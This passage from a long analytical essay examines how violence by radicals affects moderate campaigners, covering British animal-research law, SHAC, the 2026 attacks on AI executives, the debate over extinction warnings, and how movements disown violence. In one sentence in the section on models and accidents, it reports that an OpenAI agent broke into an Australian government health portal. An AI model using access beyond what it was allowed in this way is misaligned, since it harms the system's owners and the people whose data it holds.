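The 1986 act was a victory for moderates. It drew heavily on proposals from the British Veterinary Association and two reform groups, and required the Home Office to weigh an experiment's likely benefits against the harm to the animals. It passed at a time of frequent ALF raids, which may have made ministers more eager to settle the matter. But Britain had other reasons to replace the previous law, since it dated from 1876 and Europe was preparing common rules.

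In May 2004, during the crisis over Huntingdon and Oxford, the government launched the National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research. The centre funds methods that use no animals, use fewer, or cause them less suffering. At the launch, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, called for more research on animals and condemned the extremists. This resembles the top row of Gupta's table, in which a government makes concessions to moderates but not to radicals.

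Two British scientists set out the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement in animal research in 1959, in work sponsored by a welfare charity. A House of Lords committee proposed a national centre for these principles in 2002, after hearing from researchers and reformers. This history suggests that the idea did not come from the attacks. The crisis may have made it more convenient for ministers to announce the centre at the same time as a tougher measure, but they were carrying out a plan they already had.

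The European Union's 2010 directive is another reform with lawful origins. It applied the same three principles across the EU, severely restricted experiments on great apes, and set the eventual goal of replacing animals altogether. The European Parliament had asked for a revision in 2002. According to Times Higher Education's *UK terror tourists hit Europe's animal labs* (2006), serious attacks spread from Britain to other European countries in 2005. Work on the directive was therefore under way before most European governments had to deal with such attacks, and the attacks did not stop them from adopting it.

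### Phase-outs and new restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Official policy has since moved much closer to what the moderates wanted. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to test some drugs, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, on computer models and human tissue instead of animals. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would also promote such methods. Rise for Animals' *Animal Research News Roundup* (September 2026) listed further progress at the Environmental Protection Agency.

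Britain published its own strategy in November 2025. PETA UK's *The Government Must End Experiments on Animals* calls it the first such strategy to commit to phasing out all animal testing, including basic research, focusing first on tests that regulators require. PETA also warns that the plan may remain "little more than words on paper". Progress in the EU is similarly uncertain. By November 2026, Rise for Animals was reporting that the EU's phase-out depended on regulators.

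These decisions came more than ten years after SHAC closed. Animal tests often predict human reactions poorly, the alternatives have improved, and companies would like cheaper ways of testing drugs. The attacks could have contributed indirectly by making animal research more expensive, but officials gave scientific and economic reasons. The lawful movement had also kept up its demands for decades, so it had proposals ready when better alternatives became available.

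In the same months, the British government narrowed the moderates' freedom to protest. The Public Order Act 2023 had made it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure" such as railways and power stations. Regulations that took effect on 12 February 2026 added the life sciences, including animal-testing sites. The offence covers deliberate or reckless disruption and carries up to 12 months in prison. The minister argued in committee that recent protests had threatened Britain's ability to produce vaccines and treatments (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Public Order Act 2023*, 2025).

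These protests were mainly disruptive rather than violent. At MBR Acres, a company in Cambridgeshire that breeds beagles for laboratories, activists have kept a roadside camp since 2021 and have at times obstructed vehicles. According to the law firm Bates Wells, which represents one of the campaigners, police have arrested two protesters there under the new provision.

Human Rights Watch objected in *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests* (2026) that the vague wording could also cover protests about access to medicines. Writing for an organisation that defends animal research, Magee and Newbrook insist in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales* (2026) that the right to protest peacefully "is not affected in any way". They are right that the regulations do not mention banners or leaflets, but peaceful protest can include standing in a gateway, and Bates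 Wells points out that nobody has defined "interference".

The SHAC years are probably only part of the explanation for these regulations. Parliament passed the 2023 act after climate activists blockaded roads, so governments will evidently restrict protest without arson as a reason, though they do seem to need an industry they are anxious to keep. In 2004 the argument was that drug companies might leave, and in 2025 the minister pointed to more than 350,000 jobs and almost £150 billion in annual turnover. The violence probably helped to establish the idea that animal research needs special legal protection, and the government could still draw on that idea when the protests had become much milder.

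Lawful groups are now contesting the regulations in court. The charity Animal Aid argues that laboratories are not "infrastructure" in the sense Parliament intended. According to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*, the charity also complains that the government consulted the industry but no animal rights groups. Bates Wells has won permission for a second challenge, by Lawyers for Animals and a campaigner from the beagle camp. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment by early December 2026. Courts can still be receptive to moderates on this subject. *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around animal experiments is unlawful* (Price, 2026) reports that the campaign group Cruelty Free International won a ruling in August against official secrecy about animal experiments.

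## Attacks on AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In early April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots into the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a new data centre. A few days later, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither attack injured anyone. Within days, a White House adviser and an OpenAI executive blamed people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Most campaigners who give that warning want laws or treaties, so their methods are moderate even though their message is alarming. It may be too early to judge how the attacks have affected these campaigners, because only eight months have passed and the British government took years to settle on its response to SHAC.

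### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing the firebomb shortly before four in the morning on 10 April. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He was carrying a document that opposed AI, discussed human extinction and named other executives and investors.

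He faces separate federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. Courthouse News Service's *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder.

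In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the chief federal prosecutor promised to treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) left out that condition and reported that he was already treating them as domestic terrorism. Lawful groups have reason to care how loosely officials and reporters use the word "terrorism," because prosecutors in the animal research cases used a terrorism law against people who had chanted outside houses.

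Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been in an acute crisis. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, answered that the evidence showed an intent to murder. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May, and Newsday (2026) reported that the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation.

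On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward was not pursuing diversion for the time being, but said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis in April. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

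In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also looking into whether he had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though that call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The answers to these questions affect whether the attack counts as the work of a radical flank. A flank is part of a movement, as ETA plainly was. A young man who acted alone during a psychotic episode would be much less connected to other critics of AI, even if he had borrowed their vocabulary. But a trial may take years to establish his state of mind, and the public heard about his fear of extinction within days, so any harm to moderates could have come before the court considered his illness.

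### Gunfire, broken windows and blocked doors

On 12 April, two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people after someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman. OpenAI described it as unrelated, according to *Sam Altman's second thoughts* in the technology newsletter Platformer. Several headlines nevertheless used the plural "attacks" when describing events at his home. Unless new evidence appears, the shooting does not belong in a count of violence against AI.

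The evidence of an anti-technology motive is stronger in the Indianapolis shooting. The councillor, Ron Gibson, had just supported a data centre in his district, and he found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". His eight-year-old son was at home. Police had named no suspect or motive by mid-April, when The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The article cites the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, which had recorded at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Local opponents of data centres mostly object to noise and higher electricity bills. They need not believe that AI will kill anyone, and many have probably never met a campaigner who believes it.

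Late on 15 September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) noted that an AI summit was opening in the city. The damage police described was sabotage, with no sign that anyone tried to hurt people. Mila was an odd target for people worried about the dangers of AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists calling for stricter controls. The building housed some of the people most willing to discuss the risks, much as other critics were helping to supervise the vines that saboteurs pulled up at Colmar. But the vandals may have had other complaints,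 since some people oppose AI because of surveillance, war or jobs.

Stop AI, a small group founded in California in 2024, has instead broken the law through nonviolent disruption. It wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested some of them. In November 2025, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena for their trial while he was speaking at a public event. The occupation of Microsoft's Amsterdam site in November 2026 was also nonviolent.

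The violence and threats with a known or likely connection to AI in 2025 and 2026 were the firebomb, the Indianapolis shooting, some threats against officials, and the threat that led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025. The two years seem to contain a wave of attacks on the AI industry only if blocked doors, broken windows and an unexplained gunshot are counted too. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend" that April, and nothing as serious as the firebomb is on record in the months after it.

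### Who got the blame

Hours after the attack, Altman wrote a blog post connecting it with a New Yorker investigation into his honesty. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called this suggestion unsubstantiated, and the dates count against it. According to Maxwell, Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, at the start of the week the article came out, so he probably planned the trip before he could have read it. The document police found was about AI and extinction, whereas the article was about whether people could trust Altman.

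Others blamed the "doomers", a loose and usually hostile name for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that they should look hard at "what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained about irresponsible talk, saying that "when you put some of those thoughts and ideas out there ..." (Fortune, 2026). According to NonZero Newsletter, he attributed a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" to the doomers. Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, but did not single out a group.

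Simpson and colleagues had expected opponents of a movement to react like this and to cancel some of the advantage that moderates get from looking mild. The word "doomer" covers a professor who signs an open letter, a lobbyist who drafts a licensing bill and a man accused of attempted murder, so a listener may well put all three in one category. Lehane's employer was resisting several of the laws that such professors and lobbyists wanted, which is a good reason to examine his claim carefully, although it could still be true.

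Suspicion fell most directly on PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described both organisations as "facing questions", and early reports called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member or follower. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, the start-up fund Altman used to lead, wrote that Moreno-Gama had held six "community roles" in PauseAI. According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), PauseAI told reporters that he had no role in the organisation and had posted about 34 messages on its public forum in two years.

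Both statements may be accurate. On Discord, the platform that hosts the forum, a "role" is a label attached to a user's name, and many forums let people choose their own. Having six roles would show that he took part in the forum, but would not show that anyone had given him work to do. Thirty-four messages in two years is fewer than three every two months. But most people who read a headline will not know how Discord works, and the word "member" suggests a closer tie than the evidence supports.

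### The argument that warnings cause attacks

*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (Tan, 2026) makes the fullest case against the people who warn about extinction. Prominent writers say that everyone will die if companies build AI much more capable than people. Tan argues that newspapers and politicians repeat this warning because it attracts attention, and that each repetition gives it more authority. A reader who accepts the warning and judges actions only by their results can then easily conclude that one executive's life counts for less than eight billion others. Tan calls the firebomb "the predictable endpoint" of this reasoning.

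Some of the evidence supports Tan. The alleged document discussed extinction, and Moreno-Gama had written online in January that it was "nearly certain". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, concluded from his forum posts that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) likewise describes fear of extinction as his probable motive. He might have stayed in Texas if he had never encountered the idea.

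Huge numbers of people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. This is a good reason not to suspect any particular listener, as it was for most of the people whom callers reported to the FBI during the hunt for the Unabomber, but the warnings may still increase the number of attacks. Suppose that ten million Americans take the prospect of extinction seriously and that one of them attacks somebody each year. Each believer is almost certainly harmless. But if there would have been only one such attack every five years without the warnings, the warnings are responsible for four out of five attacks.

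Nobody knows that second rate, and one attack is weak evidence about it. If attacks occur independently at an average of one a year, the chance of exactly one in a given year is about 37 percent. If the average is one every five years, the chance is about 16 percent. A single firebombing in a year should therefore little more than double the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one. Lehane and Tan could be right, but in April they were much more certain than one case justified.

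Tan lists two other incidents, which support the argument less than the firebomb does. The note in the Indianapolis shooting was about data centres, and nothing known about the shooting connects it with fears of extinction. The second incident, an attack feared from a former member of Stop AI in November 2025, never took place. Public warnings of this kind also go back more than ten years. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", yet nobody appears to have attacked an AI executive's home until 2026. Tan could answer that the audience is now far larger and the technology far more impressive, but then the technology's progress is also part of the explanation.

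The defence offers another explanation. If Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis, the illness may have made him ready to act on whatever he feared, and in another year he might have fixated on something other than the warnings. Ward has an obvious interest in this account, though the court did hear that Moreno-Gama had a qualifying diagnosis. A diagnosis would not prove that the warnings were harmless, since both they and the illness could have contributed.

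### Warnings, accusations and calls to act

Moderates reply that describing a danger does not give anyone permission to attack the people responsible for it. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, told The Washington Post, in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that blaming the AI safety community was wrong. But Covarrubias conceded that some people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification for extreme action, and said preventing radicalisation should be "an active, ongoing effort".

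The reply is sound as a point about responsibility. A doctor who publishes figures on deaths from air pollution is not to blame if a reader burns down a power station. A rule against any warning that a violent person might misuse would silence people about the gravest dangers first, because those are the most likely to frighten somebody. The rule would also apply even to true warnings. If advanced AI could kill everyone, it would be reckless to keep quiet just because one listener in ten million might turn violent.

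Tan objects that some leading figures reject violence for the wrong reason. When a journalist asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, why he didn't attack data centres, he replied that such an attack wouldn't stop AI. Tan considers this restraint "strategic, not moral". The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky's answer gives no reason for restraint to a person who expects an attack to work. But Tan also describes Moreno-Gama as caring only about results, and the argument that violence fails is the one most likely to persuade such a person. A campaigner who wants to prevent attacks would be wise to argue both that violence is wrong and that it fails.

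Tan also writes that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". This refers to a 2023 article in Time, in which Yudkowsky proposed an international ban that governments would enforce, by bombing an illegal data centre if necessary. Readers may well find that frightening, but it is a proposal about how states should enforce a treaty. States also use force to uphold other rules, and supporting those rules does not mean approving of private violence.

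The defence of honest warnings is weaker when a group goes beyond describing a risk. Stop AI once said its protests were meant to slow OpenAI down "in their attempted murder of everyone". Most people and most legal systems accept the use of force to stop a murder in progress. A listener who took the phrase literally would already have part of a claim to self-defence, although the law also requires the danger to be imminent and rules out the claim when the person could turn to the police or courts. Tan also quotes a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, as saying on camera that people should burn the laboratories down. If the quotation is fair, that was a call for arson, and the defence does not cover it. Moderates can drop language like this without giving up any of their claims about risk.

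### The companies' own predictions

Platformer turned the accusation around. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Even his post after the firebomb said that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Nolan added that fear had become effective marketing, since few other companies tell customers that their product might end civilisation. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival.)

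This makes it hard for OpenAI to blame the warnings on outsiders. If talk of extinction leads to violence, it should also do so when it comes from the best-known man in the industry, whose audience is far larger than PauseAI's. Lehane could still be right despite the hypocrisy, and he might argue that the two messages differ. Executives usually describe a danger and then say their company can manage it. The bleakest critics say the danger is almost certain and the companies are making it worse, which leaves a frightened listener with less hope. No study has compared how the two messages affect people already inclined to violence, so any difference in their effects remains a guess.

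Platformer also blames the companies for making lawful reform harder. It reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. When an advocate at a nonprofit supported a later California bill on transparency, OpenAI had a sheriff's officer deliver a subpoena to the advocate's home. Platformer argues that people who believe votes and laws can restrain AI companies "will be much less likely to turn to violence". PauseAI has similarly argued that peaceful outlets are valuable.

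The theory that blocked lawful channels lead to violence is plausible, but it fits the 2026 attacks only loosely. Moderates have good reason to like it, because it implies that their own success helps protect executives. Opponents of data centres, however, were doing rather well by lawful means. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects, worth a total of $98 billion, in three months of 2025. If blocked channels were the main cause, violence should have appeared where critics were losing most heavily, but data centres were one of the issues on which they were winning. Gibson's district may have been an exception, because he backed the project against some residents' wishes. No public evidence so far shows that Moreno-Gama had followed any of these bills or despaired of them.

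### The moderates' standing before and after April

The public was already turning against AI before the firebomb. In a March NBC News poll, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. Gallup found that excitement about AI among Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year, while anger rose from 22 to 31 percent. Platformer cites another survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to do more harm than good.

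A later rise in anger would not show that the attacks had changed anyone's mind, because anger was already growing. If it kept growing at the same pace in Gallup's series, it would reach about 36 percent by November (31 + 9 × 7/12) even if the attacks had no effect. These polls measured attitudes to AI rather than to reform groups, and someone who distrusts the technology may also distrust PauseAI. A useful survey would measure opinion of named groups, as a survey about Friends of the Earth did before and after the M25 protests.

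It would also have to be large. Suppose that two separate polls of 1,000 people each put support for a group near 50 percent. The difference between them that chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. Support for Friends of the Earth rose by 2.6 points after the M25 protests, and the researchers could detect that because they questioned the same people twice. Two ordinary national polls would probably miss a change of that size in either direction.

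According to the same Washington Post report, the political scientist Robert Pape has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. This trend is worrying, but it began before the attacks and extends well beyond AI. It also doesn't directly show how people view moderates, since someone may sympathize with the firebomber and consider PauseAI timid, or be appalled by him and still want AI companies to need a licence.

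The clearest early evidence of how the attacks affected moderates' access to officials and legal freedom to campaign comes from the officials who brought the charges. They used existing laws. The judge barred Moreno-Gama from approaching or contacting Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives, and the order applied to nobody else. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that violence could not be the norm for expressing disagreement about a technology, a statement that does not condemn the disagreement itself. The FBI promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders", which may resemble the language animal rights campaigners heard when governments feared losing drug companies. Krishnan went further and blamed a whole school of thought. Because he was advising the White House on AI, this could have made it harder for the people he blamed to get a meeting, though a social media post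 is poor evidence of who gets one.

Platformer reported in April that Maine was about to become the first state to temporarily ban building data centres, and New York had proposed to stop issuing permits for three years. Legislators had started on both measures before anyone attacked Altman's home, so neither can be a concession to the firebomber. Campaigners were also already under pressure, since prosecutors had charged Stop AI's members and OpenAI had subpoenaed its critics before April.

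Haines used donations as the measure, but they would need careful handling here. Tan puts the money directed to work on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, including a single cryptocurrency gift worth over $660 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject. Those totals had built up before the attack. An organisation with large reserves could also lose half its donors without outsiders noticing for years. Small groups that rely on dues and monthly gifts would show a reaction much sooner, as SNCC and CORE did in the 1960s, so PauseAI's monthly membership and income would be more revealing than the field's total.

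### The July letter and Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 28 July, less than four months after the firebomb, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Axios's December article "AI leaders beg", Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call.

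Some of the signatories worked for companies whose executives the alleged document had named, and Altman had been the attack's intended victim. If the attack had made it disreputable to talk about slowing AI, they would have been among the least likely people to take up the idea. The letter and the call are therefore good evidence that the idea survived, at least within the industry. Amodei's position in the industry protected him, much as Bill Joy's had protected him.

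PauseAI may not have shared in that respectability. The industry could adopt part of the moderates' programme and still exclude the moderates, which in Gamson's terms would mean winning "new advantages" without "acceptance". Amodei opposes a general pause, PauseAI's central demand. But in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Campaigners could fairly call these gains, but it is unclear whether they would have any part in writing the rules.

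AI executives had been warning about AI for years before anyone threatened them, which weakens the argument that violence led them to support a slowdown. That argument rests on timing, since someone attacked Altman's home in April and by September he supported a slowdown. On this view, frightened executives chose the moderate demand to escape the radical one, much as Haines thought American officials had done in the 1960s. But the employees were asking for control over machines that improve themselves, a concern that had grown as AI took on more research, and their letter would do nothing to stop a lone attacker. Altman also could not have secured his safety by promising to slow down, because no organisation was behind the firebombing to agree to such a deal.

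### Models, accidents and data centres

In the same week as the firebomb, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. A voter who became more worried about AI that month might have been thinking of Mythos, the firebomb at Altman's gate, or neither. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health portal. The government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in November, the same month as Amodei's call. Lawsuits blaming chatbots for several deaths, including those of teenagers, had already given parents a reason to want regulation.

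These events make the moderates' warnings more believable, so they should raise support for regulation even if the attacks were lowering it. An observer who saw support rise after April could then conclude that violence had helped, when moderates would have gained more without it. An observer could also wrongly blame the firebomb if a group lost members over the summer, because people might instead have left for a local campaign against a data centre or decided that insiders like Amodei would be more effective.

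Data-centre politics offers the best chance of a fair comparison, because decisions about sites happen in hundreds of places and only a few have seen violence. A researcher could compare Indianapolis with cities that had similar projects pending and similar levels of opposition in April 2026, and record how councils voted, how many residents spoke at hearings and whether officials kept meeting the organisers. Aidt and Franck made a similar comparison for the Swing riots, using 244 constituencies. A single shooting would still provide only weak evidence, since Indianapolis may differ from the other cities in many ways and news of the attack reached councillors everywhere. Researchers cannot make even this comparison for the warnings about extinction, because the companies and the national government they are aimed at have no unaffected counterpart.

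## How moderates separate themselves from violence

Moderates seldom know an attacker well enough to have prevented the attack, but they can distance themselves from violence through what they say about it, whom they admit to their groups and when they call the police. Voters are only one audience for these choices. Ministers need to know whether a campaigner is safe to meet, and a laboratory's employees need to know whether someone is coming with a weapon. An angry young man on a group's forum may be wondering whether its members would privately approve of an attack.

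### What each measure can do

The residents' association can condemn the fire at the invented laboratory within hours. A condemnation costs nothing, so a suspicious listener gives it little weight. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the association privately approves of the fire. He expects 95 percent of groups that oppose arson to condemn it, but also 75 percent of groups that approve, since they have appearances to keep up. If the association condemns the fire, his estimate becomes

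(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

and if it stays silent, his estimate becomes

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.56

With these invented figures, condemnation lowers the listener's suspicion by about four percentage points, while silence nearly triples it. Moderates therefore have good reason to condemn an attack even if doing so impresses few people. They are more convincing when they do something a secret sympathiser would avoid. Suppose the association knows who lit the fire, and half of the groups that oppose arson would give the police the name, but only 5 percent of those that approve of it would. If the association names the arsonist, the listener's estimate of the chance that it approves of arson falls to about 2 percent.

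A code of conduct is most useful if a group adopts it before an attack. Members who have signed a promise of nonviolence know what will get them expelled, and the group can show officials that its rules predate the crime. Forum moderators can challenge violent talk, though the person they warn may just go quiet or move elsewhere. Expelling a member ends that person's claim to speak for the group, and usually the group's influence over them too. Warning the police or the likely target can directly stop an attack. Offering frightened people lawful things to do may prevent some attacks much earlier, but nobody can measure how many.

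Experiments have tested only a small part of how moderates separate themselves from violence. The Austrian study of climate groups found that moderates gained support by rejecting another group's violence, but it did not test the effect of staying silent. Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether a movement protects its reputation by expelling a violent member or reporting one to the police.

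The best evidence on moderation comes from outside the study of anti-technology activism. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a cluster of online movements focused on men's grievances. Participation rose after Reddit banned a related radical community, but not after it imposed a milder restriction called a quarantine. The finding is only a loose guide for campaign groups, because a platform that closes a whole community has far more power than a group that removes one user.

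### Tree spiking and the timber workers

Some Earth First! activists put metal spikes in trees to deter logging companies from cutting them. Supporters of tree spiking regarded it as sabotage, but a saw that hits a spike can throw fragments at nearby workers. In 1987 such an accident nearly killed George Alexander, who worked at a Louisiana-Pacific sawmill in northern California. The company blamed Earth First!, although nobody ever established who had spiked the log.

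Earth First!'s policy was to neither condemn nor condone tree spiking. Judi Bari, an Earth First! organiser with a background in trade unions, wanted an alliance with the loggers and mill workers whom many activists treated as enemies. In March 1990 Gene Lawhorn, a mill worker from Oregon, told activists at a law conference that spiking endangered workers and discredited everyone who cared about the environment, and asked them to renounce it publicly. On 11 April, Bari and other organisers from Northern California Earth First! (1990) publicly renounced it at the Louisiana-Pacific mill in Samoa, California.

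The Earth First! activists who renounced tree spiking chose their words with the workers in mind, and one organiser's notes specified "renounce", not "denounce". They promised to discourage spiking but would not condemn people who had done it, and they kept selling a sabotage manual with a disclaimer. They reserved the right to change their minds if the forests' situation got worse, and did not claim to speak for other Earth First! groups. This limited statement was still enough to win over Lawhorn, a sawmill worker who wanted a safer mill, and he joined Earth First! later.

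The renunciation did not protect the people who made it from suspicion. Six weeks later, a bomb exploded in Bari's car, seriously injuring her. The police and the FBI treated her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, as suspects. Prosecutors never charged either of them, and in 2002 a jury awarded Cherney and Bari's estate $4.4 million for violations of their rights. Investigators already thought of Earth First! as a sabotage group and evidently gave little weight to what two of its members had said at a press conference.

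The statement caused years of argument within the movement. Dave Foreman, Earth First!'s best-known founder, split with the northern Californians over the renunciation and their pledge of nonviolence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She May Be Broken, but She Remains Unbowed*. *The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3* (2015), a sympathetic history by a pseudonymous trade unionist, That Green Union Guy, reports that no groups outside northern California and southern Oregon joined the renunciation, though most never spiked trees after 1990. Mike Roselle, who had signed the statement, took it back in 1992 out of frustration that so much old forest was still being cut. Bari and Cherney then reviewed the known cases and found none in which spiking had clearly saved a stand of trees, and several in which it had broken up a promising coalition. They were hardly neutral, but they were criticizing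 a tactic that their own movement had made famous.

Bari later proposed that Earth First! stick to open, nonviolent action and leave the rest to underground groups such as the Earth Liberation Front. This would have separated the organisations without opposing the violence, and outsiders had little reason to accept the distinction while the Earth First! Journal was covering arson sympathetically. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Second Decade (1990-2000)* lists the implied endorsement of arson and some activists' sympathy for Kaczynski among the reasons more moderate members drifted away. A movement that only weakly distances itself from violence can therefore lose members as well as public approval, and the people who remain are more radical.

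### A $2,500 reward in Santa Cruz

The Humane Society of the United States, a large animal welfare charity, had a much easier decision after the Santa Cruz firebombings of August 2008, because none of its allies was defending the attacks and it had a long-standing policy against violence. It immediately offered $2,500 for information leading to a conviction. The total reward reached $50,000. UC Santa Cruz (2008) reports that the university provided $15,000 of this and the FBI $20,000.

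The charity's 5 percent share of the reward probably made little difference to the investigation, but it did more for the charity's reputation than a press release could have. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials decry attacks on UC staff* mentioned the donation, so readers learning of the firebombs also learned that an animal welfare group wanted the bombers caught. A secret sympathiser would also be reluctant to offer a reward that might lead to an arrest.

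The Humane Society Legislative Fund (2008), the charity's lobbying arm, called threats against people "ethically repugnant" and argued that they delayed progress for animals. It then restated its case for replacing and reducing animal experiments, and pointed to 74 new state animal laws that year. Those laws show that legislators were still listening to moderates, though most would probably have passed regardless of what the charity said about the Santa Cruz attacks. The Fund also suggested that the attackers might not be animal advocates, recalling that a surgical company had once hired provocateurs to discredit the movement. Without evidence about Santa Cruz, this suggestion risked sounding like an excuse.

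### Restraint inside SHAC

People who are already breaking the law may pay little attention to a charity's condemnation and more to their own comrades. Ellefsen and Busher found that fear of prison only partly explained why SHAC's supporters burned cars and threatened families for years but never killed anyone.

When the campaign against Huntingdon began in 1999, it drew militants away from the letter bombs of earlier decades. Companies were abandoning Huntingdon after noisy protests and minor damage, so worse violence seemed unnecessary. That restraint weakened in 2001, as hopes faded and the authorities jailed the founders. Even then, activists kept a firmer limit against serious injuries, which they thought would lose them public sympathy and bring more repression. Many also believed in avoiding harm to all animals, including people. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the beating of Brian Cass,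 but some prominent militants did not, or even seemed to approve.

In 2004 another group stole the remains of a farm owner's mother-in-law to force the farm to stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories. The owners gave in, but activists never repeated the tactic because it had damaged their reputation. One veteran activist called it a "master stroke" in the short term but a public relations disaster in the long term.

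The main evidence comes from interviews with 20 organisers, whom Ellefsen and Busher did not ask directly about restraint. Few belonged to the underground groups, so they may have overstated how widely others shared their limits. SHAC is also a poor model for moderates. It condemned the attack on Cass while continuing to publish the names of targets, and an outsider could reasonably conclude that it wanted to benefit from the fear while avoiding blame. In SHAC's last years, the wider animal rights movement criticised it heavily, and many activists turned to persuading the public. That criticism may have helped, but so many organisers were in prison by then that its separate effect is impossible to measure.

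### Stop AI and the lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. According to an internal message reported by WIRED, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Callers had told police that he was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an attack in progress, but it advised employees to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo.

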